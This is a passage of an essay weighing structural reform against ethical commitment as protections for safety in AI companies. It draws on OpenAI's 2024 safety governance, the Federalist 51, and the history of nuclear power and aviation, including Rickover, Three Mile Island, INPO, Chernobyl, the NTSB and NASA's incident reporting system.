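# Whether structural reform or ethical commitment better protects safety in AI organisations

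## The two positions and how an AI company makes safety decisions

Companies that build advanced AI systems repeatedly have to decide whether a system is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. People who want these decisions made well disagree about what best protects safety. Some rely on ethical commitment, meaning the values, judgement and character that lead executives and staff to put safety first. Others want structural reform, which changes who decides, who checks, who reports to whom and who pays, so that safety doesn't depend on who holds the posts. Statesmen had the same dispute over constitutions long before AI, and engineers and regulators had it over reactors and aircraft in the twentieth century.

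Hardly anyone holds either position in its pure form. People who favour ethical commitment usually accept a board of directors, and structural reformers still prefer an honest chief executive to a dishonest one. The two sides disagree about how much a company can rely on commitment or structure when safety costs money, and about what to fix first.

### Safety culture

Both sides claim the term "safety culture", which means the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats hazards, bad news and dissent. In response to the Chernobyl disaster, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a 1986 report and devoted a 1991 report to it (IAEA, 1998). Rolina (2018), in *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture*, quotes the 1991 definition, an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals" that gives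 plant safety overriding priority. The group added that safety culture is "attitudinal as well as structural". Management has to supply a framework, and individuals have to respond to it. The group looked for tangible evidence of both at every level, from governments through corporate policy to the attitudes of plant workers.

A reformer can read that definition as a demand for reporting lines and reviews, while a defender of commitment can read it as a demand for a certain kind of person. Both readings are fair, so a call to "improve the safety culture" doesn't settle the dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leans towards values in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which refers to "core values and behaviors" that come from a collective commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals. But the NRC is an outside regulator, which is itself a form of structure, and its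 *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) says the agency expects this commitment from everyone who performs or oversees the activities it regulates.

### The path of a release decision

An AI company's decision about whether to release a model usually starts with a safety team. The team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and compares the results with the company's frontier safety policy, which is a published set of rules on what safeguards each capability requires and what happens if they are missing. The team reports to executives, who make the decision, and the board may have the right to overrule them. Outside evaluators sometimes test the model too, and a regulator may demand documents. The company makes similar decisions earlier, when it starts a training run or gives a new model to its own staff, often with fewer people watching.

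A frontier safety policy is a promise a company makes about itself. Unless a law incorporates it, the people who adopted the policy can amend it, and they also judge whether the company has kept it. This is called self-certification, where a producer decides whether its own product meets the standard.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI made safety decisions as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. If the team found a dangerous capability, it had a fast track to the group's chair. The group decided whether to send a case to the company's leadership and board, and could recommend ways to reduce the risk. Leadership then chose what to do, and the board could veto that choice or order something else. On paper, a tester's concern could reach people with the power to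 stop a release.

Caputo's objection concerns who picked the people involved in safety decisions. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board. Members rotated every year, and the framework protected neither them nor the testers from removal. If the testers saw a risk and the group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors relied on these same people for the facts they would need to overrule the chief executive. This arrangement risks what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, because the testers and the advisory group both answered to the chief executive.

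It helps to sort the structures by where they stand in relation to management.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | Why it may fail to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Within management | Safety teams, advisory groups, executives who apply the frontier safety policy | The chief executive can appoint, pay and dismiss its members |
| Above management | The board, or a trust that chooses directors | It sees mostly what management shows it, and investors can press for new directors |
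| Outside the company | Regulators, courts, auditors, evaluators | It needs legal powers or the company's consent to get in, and the expertise to understand what it finds |

A company's legal form belongs with the layer above management because it determines whose interests the directors may serve. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This gives a cautious board legal protection for accepting lower profits, but it does little to compel a reluctant board, because under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

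Caputo's remedy would tie the lowest layer to the one above it. His model is the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered fourteen-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and fund the institution with interest from government securities instead of money from Congress. In an AI company, the board would ratify appointments to the safety bodies, their members would be protected from dismissal, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards AI's benefits. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

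### The case for structure

Caputo's worry about appointments and pay goes back to *The Federalist 51*, which defended the proposed US Constitution in February 1788 with a theory of how offices restrain one another. It appeared under the shared pen name Publius, and historians usually credit it to James Madison. It argues that each department of government needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They also should not depend on the others for their salaries, or their independence "would be merely nominal". Each office-holder needs the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive for doing so. This arrangement is meant to supply "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". In this spirit, an independent check is a person or body that can examine or stop a decision and whose pay, post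 and information do not depend on those who made it.

Publius qualified his argument in two ways that matter for companies. He made an exception for judges. Because they need rare qualifications, he thought they should be chosen in whatever way finds the best people, and permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever chose them. Safety experts also need rare qualifications, but members of OpenAI's advisory group in 2024 had one-year rotations, so they lacked the tenure that would free them from dependence on whoever appointed them. Publius also distrusted the absolute veto, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. A board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive has much the same problem.

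The analogy is weaker on motives. A senator can gain standing by resisting a president, whereas a safety reviewer who holds shares gains when the product ships. A company can't set rival interests against each other if they don't exist, and most of the pay inside one firm comes from the same sales. Publius also regarded the division of powers as an auxiliary precaution. The primary control was dependence on the people, which an AI company lacks because it has no electorate.

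Modern advocates of structure add that self-interest distorts people's judgement even when they are sincere. *Note on Bad Incentives* (2021), an essay on public debate, argues that bad incentives can produce bad results directly, through people acting in good faith, rather than by turning them into bad actors. For example, an AI executive who believes that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead has an honest reason to keep up with rivals, and the same reason will apply to every later release. Closed Limelike Curves, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees such a pattern in the industry's record, saying that people worried about unsafe AI founded Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and then built unsafe AI. But "unsafe" is the commenter's own verdict, and nobody knows what the same companies would have built under founders who had never worried. A better answer to the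 argument from bias is that it also applies to the people who check AI companies. An auditor who wants the next contract, or an official who hopes for a job in the industry, can misjudge just as sincerely.

Leaders also change, and they can lose their posts for the conduct that made them trustworthy. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicts that if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. A defender of commitment can answer that control of structures changes too, and that a committed staff may outlast several chief executives. This answer is more convincing where staff are hard to replace than where a rival will hire whoever agrees to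 carry on.

It is also hard to know who is trustworthy. Outsiders cannot inspect a founder's motives, and anyone can publish a statement of values, but outsiders can see whether people keep their word. *Workable Plans* advises governments to give the heads of AI companies no influence, yet it ends by ranking them. With low confidence, it names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the least bad to deal with because he has kept his word. Such track records are useful, but they provide the least evidence about the most important decision, which a leader may face only once.

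The last argument is competition. A company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to one that does not, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if OpenAI stopped, another company or country would do the dangerous thing in its place. This supports less than some reformers want, because a company loses as much ground when a trust blocks a profitable release as when a founder blocks it out of conscience. Competition is therefore an argument for the outside layer, with rules that bind every competitor, and it counts against boards and trusts as much as against good character. Defenders of commitment reply that someone has to press for such rules and that an industry leader is well placed to do it. The record of 2024 is not encouraging. As Caputo notes, OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when California considered SB 1047, a bill on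 frontier AI, and the governor vetoed it partly on such grounds.

### The case for commitment

Rules cover the hazards their drafters thought of. A frontier safety policy with thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons has no instructions for when a model does something harmful that nobody listed, which will often happen in a young technology. Someone then has to notice, care and speak up without a rule that tells them to. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, held for related reasons that responsibility must rest with an identifiable person. Structural reformers can reasonably reply that a structure need not predict hazards, because it can settle who may stop the work on any ground. But that power is useful only if the person who holds it is willing to use it, so the structure still depends on individual judgement.

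People also design, staff and repeal every structure. Madison made this point himself at Virginia's convention on the Constitution, four months after *The Federalist 51*. He told the delegates that to suppose any form of government will secure liberty without virtue in the people is "a chimerical idea". He was relying on the virtue of the people who choose their rulers, rather than on trust in the rulers themselves. In a company, the equivalent is to rely on the character of whoever picks the directors rather than that of the chief executive, though in a firm whose founders pick the directors the two are the same. Defenders of structure can answer that repeal takes time and leaves traces. A founder can change her mind in an afternoon, but to abolish a board's veto she needs votes, lawyers and usually some publicity, and opponents can use the delay.

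Some critics of AI companies go further and argue that only incentives matter, whoever is in charge. This view is self-defeating because a legislator, founder or director has to choose to create good incentives, often against their own interest, and nobody would do so if people acted only on existing incentives. These critics also treat people as too alike, when some are more easily corrupted by money and power than others. Those who resist best may shape the incentives around them to reward what they want to preserve.

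A moderate structuralist can accept all of this and still argue that safety requires less virtue. Good motives may be needed only briefly, when a company is founded or a law is passed, and the structure can then preserve them once large sums of money are involved. *What is malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that malevolent people plausibly have more motivation and ability than others to gain power, and may keep it longer. It reports that over 16% of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. These answers are weak evidence about executives, and the essay's claim about power is tentative. But if that claim is right, the process that selects leaders tends to favour malevolent people, and a policy of trusting leaders has to overcome that.

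### What the two sides disagree about, and what would count as evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The first is whether safety can hold without committed people, or without structure. The second is whether either is enough on its own. The third is where additional effort, such as another law, another hire or an hour of a director's time, would do the most good.

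The argument that people staff every structure shows at most that some ethical commitment is necessary, which is no reason to leave the board alone. The argument that interests bias even sincere people shows that commitment is insufficient, but leaves open whether any structure would be sufficient either. Both conclusions can be true, and probably most participants would accept both if someone put them that way. The disagreement is about where more effort would help most, and the answer may differ between organisations. A company with conscientious staff and a badly informed board may gain most from a new reporting line, while an inspectorate with ample powers and timid inspectors would gain little from another power.

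Cases can test the first two claims fairly directly. If luck does not explain the outcome, an organisation that stayed safe without a factor suggests that the factor is not necessary, and one that had the factor in full but failed suggests that it is not sufficient. Testing the claim about effort requires comparing similar organisations that differ in one respect, or the same organisation before and after a change.

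In every case, the evidence to look for is how a company acts when safety and production conflict. The NRC describes the traits of a positive safety culture as patterns that show when safety goals conflict with production, schedule or cost. Schedules, revenue and rivals all discourage a company from spending time and money on safety work, and this production pressure tests whether a safeguard works. A delay that lost a company a quarter's lead is better evidence than charters, value statements and organisation charts, which record intentions. So is what happened afterwards to the person who asked for the delay.

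Such evidence is scarce and skewed towards failures. Disasters lead to inquiries with thousands of pages, while a quiet decision not to release a product may leave no public record. Companies can also describe a delay as a safety measure when the product was not ready. Even a real sacrifice supports neither position until it is explained. If a chief executive halts a profitable release, we need to know whether someone else in the post would have done the same under the same rules, and whether this chief executive would have done it without oversight from a board, regulator or court.

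## Nuclear power, 1946 to 1989: separate regulators, personal responsibility and peer inspection

Nuclear power has produced decades of conflicts between safety and production, and long inquiries into the ones that ended badly. Scholars disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain and lists the usual objections: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and people disagree about its risks. She replies that we can also learn from the differences, by finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many of the objections concern weapons and treaties, so they have less force against a comparison between a power company and an AI company.

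### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to put nuclear technology under civilian control. At first the government owned every reactor, so there was no industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors, and it gave the AEC two conflicting duties. The agency had to encourage the new industry while also licensing its plants and keeping the public safe from them.

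The conflict soon affected what the agency published. In 1957 its consultants at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. When they reworked the study in the mid-1960s for the much larger reactors that utilities were ordering, the figure rose to about 45,000. The AEC did not release the new results until critics pressed for them in 1973.

The Atomic Energy Commission tried to protect its regulators. From 1961 a director of regulation reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the promotional work. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both regulation and promotion. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, opponents of nuclear power got several of the agency's own specialists to express doubts about equipment it was already licensing.

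The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It moved research and promotion to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and inspection to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Safety was only part of the motive. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research and faster approval of new plants.

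The split removed the formal conflict of interest, but the NRC took over most of the AEC's rules and regulatory staff, who brought their view of the job with them. In 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. An NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

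The commission's example was the label "generic", which the NRC gave to a safety problem that affected several plants. Once a problem had this label, the agency could finish licensing a plant without solving it, so the problems that affected the most reactors were the easiest to postpone. The failure was at least partly structural, because the label was a procedure that a reformer could have abolished. The 1974 Act changed whom the regulators worked for but not how they did their work. Even so, Japan kept its safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its experience suggests that the split was worth making.

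### Rickover's reactors

Rickover of the US Navy made the best case for ethical commitment. In "Doing a Job", a speech he gave at Columbia University near the end of his career, he said that people, not organisations or management systems, get things done. He said his office had no formal job descriptions or organisation charts. He wanted managers who knew the technical details, stayed long enough to live with their decisions, and were willing to stop work and accept the consequences when the facts were bad. He argued that if nobody could identify the person responsible for a failure, nobody had ever really been responsible.

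Rickover chose these people himself, and for about three decades he interviewed the officers who applied to the programme. Candidates remembered sitting in a chair with shortened front legs and being sent to a cupboard after a weak answer. Jimmy Carter, who applied in 1952, took the title of his autobiography, *Why Not the Best?*, from Rickover's reaction when Carter admitted that he had not always done his best at the Naval Academy.

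Rickover also accepted delays for the sake of safety. In September 1954, during dockside tests of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, a small steam pipe burst. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and could not reliably tell where else it had done so. Rickover ordered the yard to replace all the suspect piping, although the whole Navy was waiting for the ship.

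The Navy says none of its ships has ever had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, and investigators blamed neither loss on a reactor failure. But the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down as the submarine was flooding, and the cautious restart procedure took longer than the crew had. Rickover afterwards introduced a faster one.

Rickover disliked organisation charts, but his formal position was unusually strong. He ran the naval reactors branch of the AEC and the corresponding office in the Navy at the same time, so an admiral who wanted to overrule him on reactor safety had to deal with a civilian agency that had its own legal authority. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported to him, not to the local managers, and captains of nuclear ships wrote to him directly. From the late 1960s, a separate board that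 answered to the fleet commanders examined reactor crews at sea. Civilian safety advisers reviewed his designs.

He was also very hard to remove. Navy selection boards twice declined to promote him to admiral, which would have ended his career, but in 1953 his allies in Congress forced the Navy to reverse the decision. Successive presidents kept him on long past the normal retirement age. He served for 63 years, according to the Carnegie Council's *Hyman George Rickover*, and The New York Review of Books describes him as the oldest full-time employee of the federal government when President Reagan directed him to leave. Publius wanted judges to have this kind of tenure. Rickover's money also came from Congress, and he had no competitors who could take his customers if replacing a pipe caused a delay.

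Rickover thought it was wrong to ask which part of his programme made it safe. In May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island, he told a House subcommittee that people always expected him to have a simple trick they could copy. He said that each element of the programme depended on the others and that nobody could succeed by picking out one. Even "Doing a Job" calls for independent and impartial review of all work, because people make mistakes however dedicated they are.

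Rickover's departure comes close to testing whether his arrangement depended on him. An executive order of February 1982 put the arrangement in writing, and Congress later made it law. The director would hold both posts, serve for eight years and have direct access to the secretaries of energy and the Navy. The Navy has reported no reactor accident in the four decades since, under several directors, so Rickover himself was not necessary once the office existed. But this does not show that the office would have worked without people like him, because for at least the first two decades every director was an officer who had come through his selection and training.

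The same independence left few people in a position to tell Rickover when he was being careless. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for having accepted gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars over many years from General Dynamics, a shipbuilder whose work he oversaw. Nobody showed that the gifts affected a reactor, but the case does show that a person can be incorruptible about engineering and careless about other things.

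### Three Mile Island

The civilian industry hired many people from the nuclear Navy, including all four operators on duty when the accident at Three Mile Island began. They had been enlisted men rather than the officers Rickover chose personally, but they had come up through his training system. They then worked for a Pennsylvania electricity company, with less technical support and different supervisors.

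The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Meanwhile, rising pressure had opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The valve should have closed again almost at once, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

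Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators cut the flow back while the reactor was still losing water. They did so because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. About half the core melted, as engineers found out years later, though little radiation reached the public.

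In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, then the NRC's historian, calls the accident the most important single event in the history of American nuclear regulation. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It also found causes beyond the operators' mistakes. The operators had passed the NRC's examinations, but nobody had taught them to recognise this kind of leak, their procedures were confusing, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe because they believed that a plant able to survive this could survive anything smaller. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded, more bleakly, that such accidents are inevitable in systems of this kind.

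Several engineers had seen the danger. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well have damaged the core, and he recommended new instructions for operators. The manufacturer passed his memo from one department to another and had still not warned customers when the accident happened. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year pursuing what had happened at Davis-Besse. Six days before Three Mile Island, he bypassed his superiors and took his concerns to two of the commissioners.

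These men were committed to safety, but that did not help because nobody above them had a clear duty to answer. This supports the case for structure only up to a point, since Dunn's memo had a proper route through the company and stalled because managers along it did not think it was urgent. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a study by Congress's auditors, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had likewise considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing and design.

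The Kemeny Commission said the most important change needed was in attitudes at the NRC and in the industry, but most of the remedies it recommended were structural. It wanted a single administrator to replace the five NRC commissioners, an outside committee to oversee the agency, and an industry body to set its own standards and inspect plants against them. It also warned that a growing number of regulations could reduce safety if companies thought compliance was enough. President Carter kept the five-member commission and gave its chairman more power. The NRC set up an office to study operating experience and stationed resident inspectors at every plant.

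### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979, without waiting for the government, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, and it recruited heavily from the nuclear Navy. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the institute from inside and published his account in 1994 as *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry described itself this way because, after Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any plant, even one with a badly run owner, could close all of them.

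In a typical INPO inspection, a team of fifteen to twenty people, some on loan from other utilities, spent about two weeks at a plant. They watched shifts, maintenance and training, and spent less time on paperwork than the NRC's inspectors did. The team discussed its findings with the plant's managers and then presented them to the utility's chief executive, who had to respond. INPO gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly meeting in Atlanta, the head of INPO showed the grades to the chief executives, so those whose plants had done badly learned it in front of the people whose opinion they cared about most.

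The utilities' mutual insurer added financial pressure to the embarrassment by requiring INPO membership and taking the grades into account when it set premiums. The NRC could also fine a company or close its plant, which INPO could not do. Rees thinks INPO depended on this threat, because executives cooperated with their peers partly to keep the regulator out.

Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania, shows that peer pressure could fail with the kind of company that most needed to change, while the NRC could force a shutdown. INPO inspectors had criticised the plant for years, and the company's leaders had promised improvements but made few. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

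Later events reflect better on INPO. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan dealt mainly with the plant's operators and managers. In January 1988 Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, wrote a severe letter to the company, meant for its directors as well, saying that the trouble extended to the corporate leadership and that the plan did not address it. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the reactors did not restart until 1989. A federal inspector would have had difficulty telling a private company to replace its chief executive, but Pate could do it because he spoke for the other utilities. He had been just as entitled to do so in 1986, however, and the shutdown was what made the directors listen.

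Outsiders could not check any of this, because INPO kept its reports confidential. Critical Mass, a campaign group linked to Ralph Nader, sued for copies that INPO had shared with the NRC, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. INPO argued that plant staff would be less candid if the public could read what they said. This is plausible, but confidentiality also meant that the public had to trust the industry's assessment of itself.

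American plants did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which engineers use as a sign of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. In the same years, the NRC introduced new rules and resident inspectors, simulators got better, and plants matured as their crews gained experience. No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can measure its effect separately.

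INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so one company could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. AI companies, by contrast, sell to the same customers and compete for the same researchers. Hatz's review describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A similar institute for AI would have to convince such competitors that one company's disaster would hurt them all before asking them to show one another their weaknesses.

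### New owners, the same inspectors

From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from its customers, whereas the new owners kept any savings and lost revenue when their reactors generated less power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

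Catherine Hausman, an economist, tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change over the same period at plants that were not, to cancel out industry-wide trends. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation doses and the NRC's more serious enforcement actions. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the plants ran more of the time.

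Hausman's explanation is that safety and profit largely coincided. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, and a company without captive customers has to bear the loss. Her result is good evidence that profit-seeking does not always erode safety, and it rests on a before-and-after comparison, which most arguments about commitment and structure lack. One limit is that her measures cover frequent, mostly small events, while the worst accidents are too rare to appear in such data. A company that gains from avoiding shutdowns may still put off repairing a defect that will probably not cause one this year. Another is that the sales changed who profited but left the NRC, INPO and most of the staff in place, so the result is weak evidence of what the same owners would have done without inspectors.

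Davis-Besse was an example of such a gamble. In 2001 the NRC worried that reactors like this one had cracks near the top of the vessel, and it wanted early inspections. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to keep running until its planned outage, and the agency agreed to a compromise date in February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through some six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, even though Congress had relieved the regulators of the duty to promote the industry 27 years earlier.

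### Chernobyl and the origin of "safety culture"

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, happened during a safety test. The staff of Unit 4 wanted to know whether the turbine, as it slowed down after a loss of power, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They planned the test for the afternoon of 25 April 1986. The electricity controller in Kiev needed the power and asked them to wait, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to run it. The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. They began the test at 1:23 the next morning, and about 40 seconds later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

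Soviet experts presented their account of the Chernobyl accident to the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986. They mainly blamed the operators, who had broken rules and switched off safety systems. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group largely accepted this in its September 1986 report, which introduced the term "safety culture". The term was therefore first used to describe failings among control-room staff. Blaming the operators suited the Soviet authorities, who had more reactors of the same design in operation. A court sentenced the plant's director and two of its senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp.

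By the time the advisory group published its fuller definition in 1991, a Soviet commission was revising the account of the accident. In 1992 the group issued a new account that gave much more weight to the reactor's design. At low power, the reactor became more reactive as its cooling water turned to steam, so a small rise in power could cause a further rise. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When rods were inserted from the fully withdrawn position, the graphite briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core before the rest of the rod could stop it.

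Specialists had known about the flaw in the rods since tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other organisations about it and planned changes, but had not made the changes at Chernobyl, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. The group also withdrew some of its charges against the operators. No rule, for instance, had forbidden them to run the reactor at such low power. It still criticised them for going ahead with a test in conditions they had not planned for and for leaving too few rods in the core.

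The group kept the term "safety culture" but applied it more widely, now finding the deficiency in the organisations that designed, operated and regulated Soviet reactors as well as at the plant. The Soviet regulator was only a few years old and lacked the independence and resources to force changes on the ministries that built and ran the reactors. Operators of better character might have stopped the test earlier in the night, but they still would not have known that, with the rods where they were, pressing the shutdown button would probably set off the surge.

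## Aviation, 1974 to 2008: independent investigation, protected reporting and crew training

Soviet specialists knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods, but the operators did not. Twelve years earlier, American pilots had died because a warning from another airline's crew had not reached them. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles Airport in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),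 which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

### An investigator that cannot regulate

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents, but placed it in the Department of Transportation. That department also contains the FAA, which writes airline safety rules and runs air traffic control, so investigators could have to criticise their own parent organisation. The *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (US Congress, 1975) made the Board a separate agency. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency.

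The US Code requires the Board to investigate every civil aircraft accident and establish the facts and probable cause. The Board also investigates rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. The fixed terms protect members only as long as presidents respect those terms. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

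The Board can recommend a new rule but cannot impose one. If it wrote the rules, it would sometimes have to judge whether its own rule had caused a crash, the position the Atomic Energy Commission was in before 1974. But others can ignore its recommendations. In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the Board recommended changes to the door. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and 346 people died.

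The Board cannot give orders, so it relies mainly on publication. The US Code requires the transport secretary to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, so after the next accident Congress and the press can find out who refused a recommendation and when. The Board's report on TWA 514, adopted in November 1975, was blunt. Members disagreed about whether the crew or the controllers were mainly at fault, but the report also listed among the causes the FAA's failure to clear up the confusing terminology, which it had known about for years.

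The NTSB says that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. This is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, though the Board itself decides when to close a recommendation, and the figure counts a revised checklist the same as a redesigned door. The Board also depends on the knowledge of manufacturers and airlines, which take part in its investigations because they understand the aircraft best. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that some experts wanted the Board to rely more on government laboratories and universities, to reduce the risk of bias.

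### Reports that the regulator cannot trace

Accident investigations begin after people have died, so the FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975 to learn from near misses like United's. It promised not to punish those who came forward. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, in which pilots believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Pilots also had reason to hold back because the FAA could suspend their licences for the mistakes it was asking them to describe.

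The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the scheme. NASA already studied human error in aviation and had no power to discipline anyone. Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA paid for the system and NASA controlled the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard describes how staff handled a report when he directed the system. A lawyer with an aviation background read it first and sent any account of a crime or an accident, with the name attached, to the Justice Department or the NTSB. An analyst, usually a former pilot or controller, read the rest and could telephone the reporter with questions. The analyst then detached the strip with the reporter's name, stamped it and posted it back, and deleted the names of people and companies from the text. After that, NASA could no longer tell the FAA who had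 written the report.

The scheme offers two sorts of immunity. Use immunity means the FAA may not base a penalty on a report or anything derived from it. Transactional immunity means the FAA waives the penalty even if it learns of the mistake in some other way. At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Since 1979, only the person who filed it benefits, and only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The reporter must also prove that they sent the report within ten days, with the returned strip serving as the receipt. The FAA can still record a violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. Reynard thinks such a scheme might survive without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

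A case from the system's first three months shows what this protection is for. A pilot flying home at night with his family could not turn on the runway lights, which pilots at that airfield had to control by radio. The nearest alternative was 50 miles away and would have left them without transport home. He tried to find the runway with his landing lights and narrowly avoided a serious accident. NASA alerted the FAA only that the radio-controlled lights at a certain airport in Illinois were unreliable. The FAA replied that the state's aviation authority was checking them and would repair or replace them if they were faulty. The pilot would probably not have admitted his bad decision to his regulator, but his report to NASA got the lights checked.

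In those three months NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). About 99% of reporters gave their names, which suggests that they trusted NASA to remove them. The FAA and others answered 108 of the alerts and reported action on 70, although in 19 of those cases the work had begun before the alert arrived. Removing the details also made incidents harder to investigate, and the FAA complained that it had too little information to trace what had happened in a near collision at Spokane.

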